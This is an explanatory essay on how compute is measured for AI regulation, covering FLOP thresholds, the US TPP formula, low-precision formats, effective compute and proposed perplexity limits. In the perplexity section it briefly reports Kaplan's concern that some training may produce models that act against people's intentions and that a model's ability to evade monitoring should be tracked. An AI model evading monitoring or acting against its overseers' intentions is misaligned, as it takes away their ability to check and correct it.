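# Defining compute units for AI rules that stay meaningful as chips change

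## What a compute unit measures, and which rules depend on one

Several governments now regulate artificial intelligence partly by the amount of computing it uses. The European Union puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of arithmetic operations to train. The United States restricts exports of chips above a set speed. A draft treaty against building superintelligence sets a limit for clusters of chips. Each of these rules needs a compute unit, a stated way of counting computing, so that a regulator, a chip maker and a court get the same number from the same facts.

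Computing appeals to lawmakers because it is physical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, that governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and that operations can be counted in a way that data and algorithms cannot. But counting operations is harder than it looks, because a chip has several speeds and designers improve them at different rates.

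### What the chip does

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, which engineers call weights. Running the model means multiplying the numbers that encode a user's text by these weights and adding up the products, layer after layer. The basic step is the multiply-accumulate: multiply two numbers, then add the product to a running total. Chip makers count this as two operations, and US export law adopts the same convention in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). (The Bureau, or BIS, is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.)

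A model with 400 billion weights, all in use, needs roughly 800 billion operations for each word or piece of a word it handles. Training adds a backward pass, in which the chip works out how much each weight contributed to the model's error. That roughly triples the arithmetic, and a training run repeats it over trillions of words. Engineers call one of these operations a FLOP when the numbers are floating-point, meaning they are stored with an exponent so that they can be very large or very small. FLOP/s, the number of these operations per second, measures speed rather than the total amount of computation.

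A number format sets how many bits a chip uses for each number. Sixteen bits can represent at most 65,536 different values, eight bits 256, and four bits 16. Shorter numbers are less precise, but they need smaller circuits and less data moved to and from memory, so a chip can often do about twice as many operations per second each time the length halves. Physics simulations commonly use 64-bit numbers (FP64). AI developers have moved from 32 bits to 16 (FP16) and 8 (FP8), and now in part to 4 (FP4), as they learned how much they could round numbers without making a model much worse. An operation therefore represents a different amount of work in each format.

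Some chips can also skip multiplications by zero if the zeros fall in a set pattern, a feature called sparsity. On several generations of Nvidia chips, the pattern is two zeros in every four values, and using it doubles the advertised speed. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H100, its main AI chip of 2022 to 2024, and notes in a footnote that this figure assumes sparsity. The dense speed, with every value computed, is half that. Developers rarely train large models with the zeros enforced, so the dense figure, which US export law uses, is the better guide.

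A chip's speed in running a model depends on memory bandwidth as well as arithmetic, because the chip has to fetch each of the model's weights from memory before using it. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can do so. In one second an H100 can perform about 990 trillion dense 16-bit operations and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes, or roughly 295 operations for every byte. But when a model writes a reply to a single user, the chip performs only two operations with each two-byte weight it fetches. That is one operation per byte, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users together, so that the chip uses each fetched weight for all of them. Training similarly uses each fetched weight on thousands of words at once.

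Large models do not fit on one chip, so operators split them across many. The chips exchange partial results over the links between them, called the interconnect. If the links are slow, even fast chips sit idle waiting for data. US export rules used link speed as a criterion for controlling chips until October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped it, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

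All of this keeps chips below their peak speed, which is a theoretical maximum. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves, and it is usually between 35% and 50% for well-tuned training. Meta reported 38–43% when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024. Utilisation can be as low as 10–20% for badly tuned work.

### A total, a speed and a capacity

FLOP measures the total number of operations in a training run, and FLOP/s measures the speed of a chip. The installed capacity of a cluster or a country is the sum of the speeds of all its chips, including those that are switched off. The abbreviations are easy to confuse because many writers use "FLOPs" for the number of operations and "FLOPS" for the speed.

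Meta's run shows how the three are related. Each H100 has a peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Meta used up to about 16,000 of them, an installed capacity of about 1.6 × 10^19 operations per second. The run used about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which would take a little over two months at 40% utilisation.

Rules with similar-looking thresholds can govern different things. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters with fast networking and a capacity above 10^20 operations per second, as Ansari recounts. The EU's threshold is a total of 10^25 operations, so neither number is stricter than the other. A cluster exactly at the American threshold, running at 40% utilisation, would reach the European total in about three days.

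### Reference chips

The table lists nine chips that show how much designs have diverged. The figures come from the makers and are rounded. Speeds are peak rates for dense computation, in trillions of operations per second, and link bandwidth is the total for both directions. A dash means the maker advertises no speed in that format.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link bandwidth (GB/s) |
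|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 624 (integer) | 1,248 (integer) | 2.0 | 600 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 990 | 1,979 | – | 3.35 | 900 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | – | 4.0 | 900 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 8 | 1,800 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 22 | 3,600 |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | 2,615 | – | 6.0 | 896 |
| Google TPU7x (Ironwood) | 2,307 | 4,614 | – | 7.4 | 1,200 |
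| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 1,504 (integer) | – | 3.2 | 784 |
| Groq LPU, first generation | 188 | 750 (integer) | – | 80 (on-chip) | 480 |

Chips with the same product name can differ in speed. The H100 also comes as a plug-in card that is about a quarter slower than the SXM version above, and the B300 in Nvidia's eight-chip servers is about a tenth slower at 8 and 16 bits than the rack version listed here. For Rubin, Nvidia advertises a second 4-bit figure, 50,000, for running models rather than training them, and a drafter would have to decide whether that figure counts as dense. Chipmakers also revise their spec sheets, so a rule that uses one of these numbers should cite a dated document.

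A unit that counts only arithmetic puts the H20 and the Groq chip well below the H100, although either can beat it at generating text for a few users. Nvidia built the H20 for China under the export limits. It has 15% of the H100's 16-bit speed, but more memory bandwidth and the same links. Groq's chip has no separate memory stacks. It keeps 230 megabytes of memory on the processor itself and reads it at 80 terabytes per second (a later Groq chip reaches 150). Because each chip holds so little, a large model needs hundreds of them.

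### The limits that depend on a unit

These are the main limits as they stood at the start of December 2026, with the quantity that each one governs.

- EU, training run: 10^25 operations. Developers above it must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, as Ansari describes.
- California and New York, training run: 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 already applies, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.
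- US, single chip: 4,800 TPP (Total Processing Performance), a score that multiplies dense speed by the bit length of the format. A chip with only 1,600 TPP also falls under the strictest controls if it packs enough performance into each square millimetre.
- US, chips bound for China: 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Below both figures an exporter can get case-by-case review in place of a presumed refusal, if it meets the other conditions in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.
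- US, data centres serving companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries or Macau: 12,000,000 TPP in total, at one site or several linked ones, since 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).
- Draft treaty, cluster: 16 H100-equivalents, which its text also states as 253,440 TPP. No country has adopted it.

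Officials devised TPP for export licensing, but it is now also used to set tariffs. The law firm Pillsbury describes a 25% US tariff on chips that fall within narrow bands of TPP and memory bandwidth, one of which runs from 14,000 to 17,500 TPP. A change to the definition of TPP would therefore affect both export licensing and the tariff.

Older summaries may be out of date, because both the European and the American texts changed in 2026. The EU amended its AI Act in May. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide that its research service updated in October 2026, presents the amendments as a response to missing technical standards and unfinished national oversight. That gives no reason to think the 10^25 figure changed, but the amended Act is the text to cite. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), formally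 cancels the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have capped countries' imports in TPP but which the Bureau never enforced. Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November rule includes nothing on the 4,800 score.

The November limit also closes a gap in the rules on remote access. Wiley Rein, another law firm, explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that US export controls had not previously barred data centres from renting out computing to customers in places where shipping the chips would need a licence. Regulators therefore needed a measure of total capacity, and they used the sum of the chips' TPP scores. Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, those chips would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, and about half as long in 8-bit arithmetic.

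### One chip, two scores

Rubin, Nvidia's successor to the B300, is 3.5 times as fast as that chip at 8 bits but only 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits. Both ratios are correct, and both compare dense peak speeds.

The draft treaty defines an H100-equivalent in two ways, as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second or as 15,840 TPP, and the two definitions give different counts for Rubin. They agree for the H100 because it does almost exactly twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so the shorter bit length cancels the higher speed. Rubin does more than four times as many at 8 bits as at 16. By 16-bit speed, one Rubin chip is about 4 H100-equivalents, so an owner could keep three under the limit of 16, and a fourth would go just over it. By TPP, using the format with the highest score as US export law does, the same chip is nearly 9 H100-equivalents, and the owner could keep only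 one.

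## Deciding what the unit should hold constant

Whether a Rubin chip should count as 4 H100-equivalents or nearly 9 depends on what the unit is for. A rule meant to limit arithmetic can use a different count from one meant to limit what a developer can build. Drafters need to settle the unit's purpose before they consider number formats or memory, because the purpose determines which changes in technology should change the count.

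A unit can hold any of four things constant:

- Arithmetic: one unit always stands for the same number of operations, as in the EU's threshold of 10^25.
- Useful work on a fixed task: one unit is the computing needed to finish a stated job, such as training a particular model on a particular set of texts. A chip that finishes in half the time counts double, whatever its spec sheet says.
- Money: one unit is whatever computing a given sum buys.
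- Capability: one unit is a model of a given ability, however little computing it took.

A drafter can set limits in all four units that agree on the day a rule starts. Suppose a training run costs $100 million, and the drafter sets the limit in each unit at exactly the size of that run. Some years later, a dollar buys four times as much arithmetic, counted at the chips' peak speed, but only twice as much of the fixed task, because memory has improved more slowly. Better training methods also let developers reach the same capability with a quarter of the work. All three trends are real, though the figures here are invented.

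| What the limit fixes | Largest run now allowed | Work the old methods would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | $25 million | 2 times the original run |
| Useful work | $50 million | 4 times |
| Money | $100 million | 8 times |
| Capability | $12.5 million | the same as the original run |

Three of the four limits have loosened without anyone amending them, and the money limit has loosened most. The capability limit still stops the same models, but a developer can now reach it with an eighth of the original budget, so it affects many more firms.

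### The dispute over counting operations

The case for a plain operation count is largely administrative. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that a developer can estimate the number of operations cheaply before training starts. A cloud provider can check the figure without learning the developer's technical secrets. Cheating is difficult because, with the same methods, fewer operations generally produce a weaker model. Operations also cost money, so a high threshold spares small firms and universities.

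Heim and Koessler also argue that the count tracks risk, though only roughly. More training compute lowers a model's loss, which is its error in predicting text. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or if it fails. But capability doesn't rise evenly as loss falls. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions could hardly add or multiply until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when their scores jumped. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use the threshold only to choose which models to examine. Tests of each model would then determine what precautions its developer has to take.

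Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the opposing case in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, to support a fixed threshold. Small models keep outperforming larger ones. Within a year, Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion, and took about a fifth as many operations to train. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, or let it compute for longer before it answers. Hooker added that governments had not justified the numbers they chose. She preferred thresholds that change as the field does, and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

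Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant problems but had neglected the purpose of the thresholds. A first filter can tolerate considerable error if a closer examination follows, but it must still catch the models that matter, which has become harder. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that most AI laws assume capability comes from ever larger pretraining runs (the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text), while companies were turning to models that reason at length when answering. A count of training operations leaves out the computing used to produce answers.

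In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. These models included some of the most capable available, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a report from a Chinese news site. If California and New York count operations the way Anthropic does, the models fall below the threshold in both states' laws. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is much weaker and took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Most of the 2026 Claude models took less than three times as many, so additional operations cannot be the main reason they are more capable.

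So Hooker was right that fixed numbers would age badly. Her evidence is stronger against the 10^26 threshold than against operations as a unit, since a legislature could lower the number and keep the unit, though someone would have to keep lowering it.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is an attempt to put that adjustment into the unit. It counts operations and then scales the count up to credit better methods. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk than a plain count, and much harder to measure. The basic estimate has five steps:

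1. Choose a measure of performance, usually loss on text that the models have not seen.
2. Train models of several sizes with the old method, and plot their loss against the operations used.
3. Do the same with the new method.
4. Pick one level of loss and read off how many operations each method needs to reach it. The old number divided by the new one is the efficiency gain.
5. Multiply the operations in any new run by that gain.

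If the old method needs 10^25 operations and the new one needs 2.5 × 10^24, the gain is 4. A run of 5 × 10^25 operations with the new method then counts as 2 × 10^26 effective operations, which moves it from half of California's threshold to twice the threshold.

Regulators would need a figure for algorithmic progress across the whole field, and published estimates differ widely. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* uses an older estimate that better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, or a factor of 16 over three years. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in the essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the gain was about fourfold a year, or a factor of 64 over three years.

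Hans Gundlach and colleagues got a much lower figure for small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or roughly a doubling every nine months. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the main innovations of those years in small training runs, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that other innovations added less than another tenfold. Together, that is less than a hundredfold gain over eleven years, or less than about 3.5-fold over three years.

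Most of the discrepancy came from scale. The largest single advance of the period was the move from LSTMs, which read text one piece at a time, to transformers, which process many pieces at once. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gain from this move grows with the size of the run. Extrapolating to the largest runs of 2023, they could account for a 6,930-fold improvement.

A little algebra shows why the multiplier can depend on scale. Suppose loss falls with compute C as A × C^(−α) under the old method and as B × C^(−β) under the new one. (This ignores the floor that loss cannot go below.) Setting the two equal shows that a new-method run of C operations matches an old-method run of (A/B)^(1/α) × C^(β/α) operations. Dividing by C gives the gain:

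gain = (A/B)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

When α and β are equal, the gain does not depend on C, so one multiplier applies to every run. If β is a fifth larger than α, the gain grows about fourfold for every thousandfold increase in the size of the run. A multiplier measured in small experiments would then understate the gain for the large runs that a threshold is meant to cover.

The baseline and the task also matter. Progress since 2012 looks far larger when measured against an LSTM than against an early transformer. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times the training compute on some tasks, but the same improvements have no effect on pretraining loss because they come after pretraining.

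A drafter in 2026 could therefore defend a three-year multiplier of 3.5, 16 or 64. The choice would determine which developers the law covers, so developers would have strong reason to contest it. Each developer also uses its own secret methods, so an accurate multiplier would require disclosures that a plain count does not.

### Dollar thresholds

California nearly adopted a limit measured in money. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million to train, at market prices for cloud computing. The cost test would have kept the law from applying to developers with small budgets as computing got cheaper. Newsom objected to singling out the largest and most expensive models, since smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

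The two tests would have given different results as computing prices fell. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, so the bill would have covered the model. Below about $1.43 an hour, the same run would cost less than $100 million and the developer would have been exempt.

SB 1047 would have adjusted the $100 million each year for consumer prices. That would have let the limit cover even more computing over time, because consumer prices usually rise while the price of computing falls. A dollar limit needs a price index for computing to hold the amount of computing constant. Someone also has to put a price on chips that a developer owns or, in Google's case, designs for itself. The drift is less of a problem when the limit is meant to exempt small firms, and legislators may even want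 it. A fixed sum of money is the weakest of the four choices for a safety limit.

### Limits on capability

Leading AI companies have begun to discuss limits on what models can do, regardless of the compute used to build them. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman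 and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Before each token (a word or piece of a word), the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures loss on private computer code that it has kept out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on that code, a perplexity of 2.7, and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about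 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

For a regulator, perplexity has a clear advantage over an operation count because it reflects better pretraining methods as well as more computing, without anyone having to estimate a multiplier. For this reason, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, called it "directionally much better than just compute" in a comment reproduced in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

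Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, as 凤凰网科技 reported, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

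Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure with almost no downside by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. The third is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

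OpenAI's own scores support the first objection. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the models improved greatly in that time. Pachocki did propose combining perplexity with "other measurements", but those would have to capture much of the improvement.

Even within pretraining, the number depends on how each company measures it. OpenAI and Anthropic test on different private code. They also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, observed that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 250. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 350, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.71. Dividing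 by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

Perplexity can also rank models wrongly, because it penalises misplaced confidence. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses when this happens. For example, when choosing between two answers, a model that is right 80% of the time and always gives its preferred answer a probability of 80% has a loss of 0.50. A model that is right 85% of the time but always gives its preferred answer a probability of 99% has a loss of 0.70, so the more accurate model looks worse.

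### Which changes belong in the unit

Perplexity is a property of models, so a rule about hardware cannot use it. Such a rule should not include training methods either. If an H100-equivalent took account of algorithms, the official size of every data centre would change each time researchers found a better way to train models, and an owner could suddenly be breaking the law without having changed their cluster. Lowering the threshold can have the same effect, but an identifiable authority makes that decision on a known date and can give owners notice.

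A workable rule is to put into the unit whatever two inspectors could establish from the chip itself, such as its speed in each number format, memory bandwidth and link speed. Everything else, including algorithms, prices, later training and the danger of the resulting model, is left to the threshold. The unit should therefore account for changes in how quickly a chip finishes a fixed task, while the threshold should move with changes in how capable a model the developer gets from that task.

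By this rule, a hardware unit should be designed to hold useful work constant, with arithmetic used only as an approximation that is easier to check. In the example with the $100 million run, the limit on useful work loosened fourfold, which was exactly the gain from better methods, so a regulator could restore the limit by dividing it by four. The arithmetic limit loosened only twofold, because peak speed overstated what the new chips could do and so masked half of that gain. A regulator could not count on peak speed to overstate the next generation of chips in the same way.

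A plain operation count is still the most practical first filter for training runs. Capability tests can inform the threshold, even where they are too unreliable to serve as the limit itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests revising the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computing than its predecessors needed.

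Another option is to keep computing as the unit but count only some of its uses. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit the computing that AI companies spend on making models more capable and leave them free to use the rest on safety. They want a definition that experts apply consistently and that still works when companies relabel their projects. Such a definition is much harder to write for a computation's purpose than for its size, and they accept that counting all of an AI company's computing would be easier to enforce.

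## Putting different number formats on one scale

To give a chip a single score, a drafter has to decide how many operations in one number format equal one operation in another. For example, one chip might perform 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second and another 4,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. If four 4-bit operations count as one 16-bit operation, the chips get the same score. If the two kinds of operation count equally, the second chip scores four times as high as the first, and if sixteen 4-bit operations count as one 16-bit operation, it scores a quarter as high.

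### Four exchange rates

The simplest conversion rate is one for one, which counts an operation the same in every format. It needs no definitions, but it lets a chip maker raise a chip's count cheaply by adding circuits for very short numbers.

A second option is to count operations in proportion to their bits, so that four 4-bit operations equal one 16-bit operation. A 4-bit number takes up a quarter of the memory and wiring of a 16-bit number. US export law counts operations this way.

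A third option is to count operations in proportion to the circuit area they need. A hardware multiplier works like long multiplication on paper, combining every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its size grows with the square of the number of digits. For floating-point numbers, this applies only to the significant digits. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, has eight significant bits, and the usual 4-bit format has two. A BF16 multiplication therefore needs 64 small products and a 4-bit one needs 4, a ratio of sixteen to one. The actual difference in area is smaller, because the chip adds up the products in a longer format regardless of input length.

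Nvidia's designs fall between the second and third rates. According to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), 4-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as 16-bit on the GB200 and six times as fast on the GB300. On Rubin it is almost nine times as fast.

The last option is to convert by training value, the number of 4-bit operations a developer needs to match the result of one 16-bit operation. A hardware unit should represent a constant amount of useful work, and this rate comes closest to doing that, but an inspector cannot determine it from the chip.

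The choice of rate matters a great deal for recent chips. The table shows how many H100-equivalents three of them count as under the first three rates, with every chip scored in the format that gives it the highest score. The B200 and B300 are the versions in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks.

| 4-bit operations per 16-bit operation | B200 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one for one) | 5.1 | 7.6 | 17.7 |
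| 4 (by bits) | 2.5 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| 16 (by area) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

### The US formula

The first version of the US chip controls, in October 2022, multiplied a chip's bits by its TOPS (trillions of operations per second). Exporters complained that the rule did not define "operations" and that the industry used the word inconsistently. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) agreed, and replaced the measure with Total Processing Performance:

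TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second, the chip could perform at its theoretical peak. Each one counts as two operations, so the maker's advertised speed is normally 2 × MacTOPS. Bit length is the number of bits in the longer of the two numbers that the chip multiplies. The running total may have 32 bits, but that does not affect the score. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

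The formula follows from the requirement that a chip's score stay the same if it does twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. If the score is speed multiplied by a weight for each format, the 8-bit weight must be half the 16-bit weight, and the 4-bit weight must be a quarter of the 16-bit weight. The simplest weight that fits is the bit length itself. In the rule's own example, a chip reaches the 4,800 threshold with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

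An H100 performs about 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates per second at 16 bits and twice as many at 8 bits:

- 16 bits: 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832
- 8 bits: 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

The older A100 is just as regular. It scores 4,992 at 16, 8 and 4 bits, slightly above the threshold each time.

The rule counts only dense speed. Counting sparse speed would double the H100's score to 31,664, and half of that would come from multiplications by zero that the chip skips.

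As CSET explains, an exporter calculates the dense score at every bit length the chip supports and reports the highest. A licensing officer cannot know which format a buyer will use, and the buyer can change it later. If exporters could choose the format, they would pick the one with the lowest score. They would then report Rubin at 64,000, its score at 16 bits, instead of 140,000, its score at 8 or 4 bits.

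The definition of bit length is ambiguous when numbers share a scale factor. In NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, every block of sixteen numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes up an average of 4.5 bits. The rule refers to the inputs of the multiplication, which suggests a bit length of 4. A new rule should specify 4, because using 4.5 would raise a chip's 4-bit score by an eighth.

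### A higher score with the same 16-bit speed

If a chip is rated by its highest score across formats, its maker can raise that rating by speeding up only one format. The B200 and B300 run at the same speed at 16 and 8 bits, but the B300 is 50% faster at 4 bits.

| Format | B200 speed | B200 score | B300 speed | B300 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2,500 | 40,000 | 2,500 | 40,000 |
| 8-bit | 5,000 | 40,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
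| 4-bit | 10,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 |

The B300's TPP is therefore 50% higher than the B200's, although the B300 is no faster for a developer who trains at 8 or 16 bits. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's limit of 12,000,000 TPP for data centres serving Chinese companies, an operator could install 300 B200s but only 200 B300s.

*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the US think tank IFP, warned that TPP can mislead when used to compare generations of chips, because many workloads cannot use the newer chips' 4-bit speed. IFP forecast that if no US chips reached China, the United States would gain 21 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 with Nvidia's latest chips counted at 8 bits, and 49 times as much with them counted at 4 bits.

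IFP also noted that an older chip can store a model's weights in 4 bits and calculate in 8. When memory limits how fast the model generates output, this gives the older chip much of the benefit of 4-bit numbers without 4-bit arithmetic.

In December 2025, IFP's industry contacts knew of no AI company using the extra 4-bit speed for training. A regulator who left 4-bit speed out of the score for that reason would soon have had to add it, because in 2026 Nvidia trained a model with 550 billion weights mostly in 4-bit arithmetic.

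### The draft treaty's two counting rules

Under the proposed treaty on superintelligence, an inspector measures a training run by the equivalent number of FP16 operations or the raw total in the formats used, whichever is higher. The inspector measures a chip by its TPP.

The treaty does not say how to convert operations to FP16 equivalents. If the conversion is by bits, a 32-bit operation counts as two FP16 operations. A 4-bit operation converts to a quarter of one, but it still counts in full because the treaty uses the higher of the raw and converted totals. A developer therefore cannot fit a larger run under the limit by switching to shorter numbers.

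For chips, one H100-equivalent is 3,960 trillion operations per second at 4 bits, four times the figure at 16 bits. So a 4-bit operation counts as a full operation when measuring a training run, but as only a quarter of a 16-bit operation when measuring a chip's speed.

Four B300s, for example, have a combined TPP of 240,000, just under the treaty's limit of 253,440 for an unregistered cluster. At 40% utilisation, they would take about eight years to perform 10^24 operations at 16 bits, and about sixteen months at 4 bits. The cluster's official size is the same in both cases, but its owner would use up a training allowance six times as fast at 4 bits.

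The wording also leaves open whether an inspector should compare the two counts for each operation or only for the whole run. Suppose a run has 10^23 operations at 32 bits and 9 × 10^23 at 4 bits. Comparing totals for the whole run gives 10^24, because the raw count is higher than the FP16 equivalent of 4.25 × 10^23. Taking the higher count for each operation gives 1.1 × 10^24. A developer near a limit would have reason to argue for the whole-run comparison.

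Whether it makes sense to have different rates for runs and chips depends on how much a 4-bit operation contributes to training.

### What low-precision operations are worth

Early evidence favoured 8 bits. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small language models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. Most had between 30 million and 220 million weights, and the largest had 1.7 billion. None trained on more than 26 billion tokens. Kumar and colleagues found that a model with N weights trained at P bits behaves like a smaller model at full precision, with an effective size of about

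N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

where γ is a constant that measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. They assumed that the cost of an operation was proportional to its bits, which is the exchange rate built into TPP. With a fixed budget, the best precision came out at 7 to 8 bits. They warned that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large to reach the same loss.

Later work undermined that as a general rule. *QuEST* (2025) used a better training method and found that the best precision was about 4 bits. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the formula from Kumar and colleagues predicted poorly at low precision. The paper's replacement formula also accounts for how a format divides its bits between exponent and significant digits, and how many numbers share a scale factor. Two formats with the same bit length can therefore be worth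 different amounts.

Nvidia then tried 4-bit training on a much larger scale. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* describes a model with 12 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens. The 4-bit format can represent only fifteen values, so the method relies on several techniques. One is to round up or down at random, with the closer value more likely. For example, 2.4 lies between the available values 2 and 3 and is rounded up in 40% of cases, so that the errors average out. Another is to keep about 16% of the main layers at 16 bits.

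The model's loss stayed within 1% of a matching 8-bit model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. Its scores on general knowledge and mathematics were about the same, but it averaged 56.7 on coding, compared with 59.5 for the 8-bit model. Nvidia's researchers suspected that noise in the tests explained part of that difference.

The gap has since narrowed in larger models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a gap from 16-bit training of under 1% for a model using 3 billion weights per token, and under 0.6% for one using 8 billion. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes switching a copy of the next model in the family to 8 bits late in training. The copy's loss improved, but its scores on tasks did not.

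*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) covers the largest of these models, which has 550 billion weights, uses 55 billion of them for each token, and trained on 20 trillion tokens. Because a second full run at 16 bits would have been very expensive, Nvidia copied the model at three points in training, continued each copy at 16 bits for 74 billion tokens, and found an average gap below 0.4%. This method may understate the gap, since each copy had already done most of its training at 4 bits.

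Results for the same format also depend on the training recipe. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes a correction for unusually large values that reduced the gap from 0.94% to 0.59% in a 1.3-billion-weight model. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), six 4-bit recipes for the same 8-billion-weight model ended between 0.87% and 2.88% above 16-bit training.

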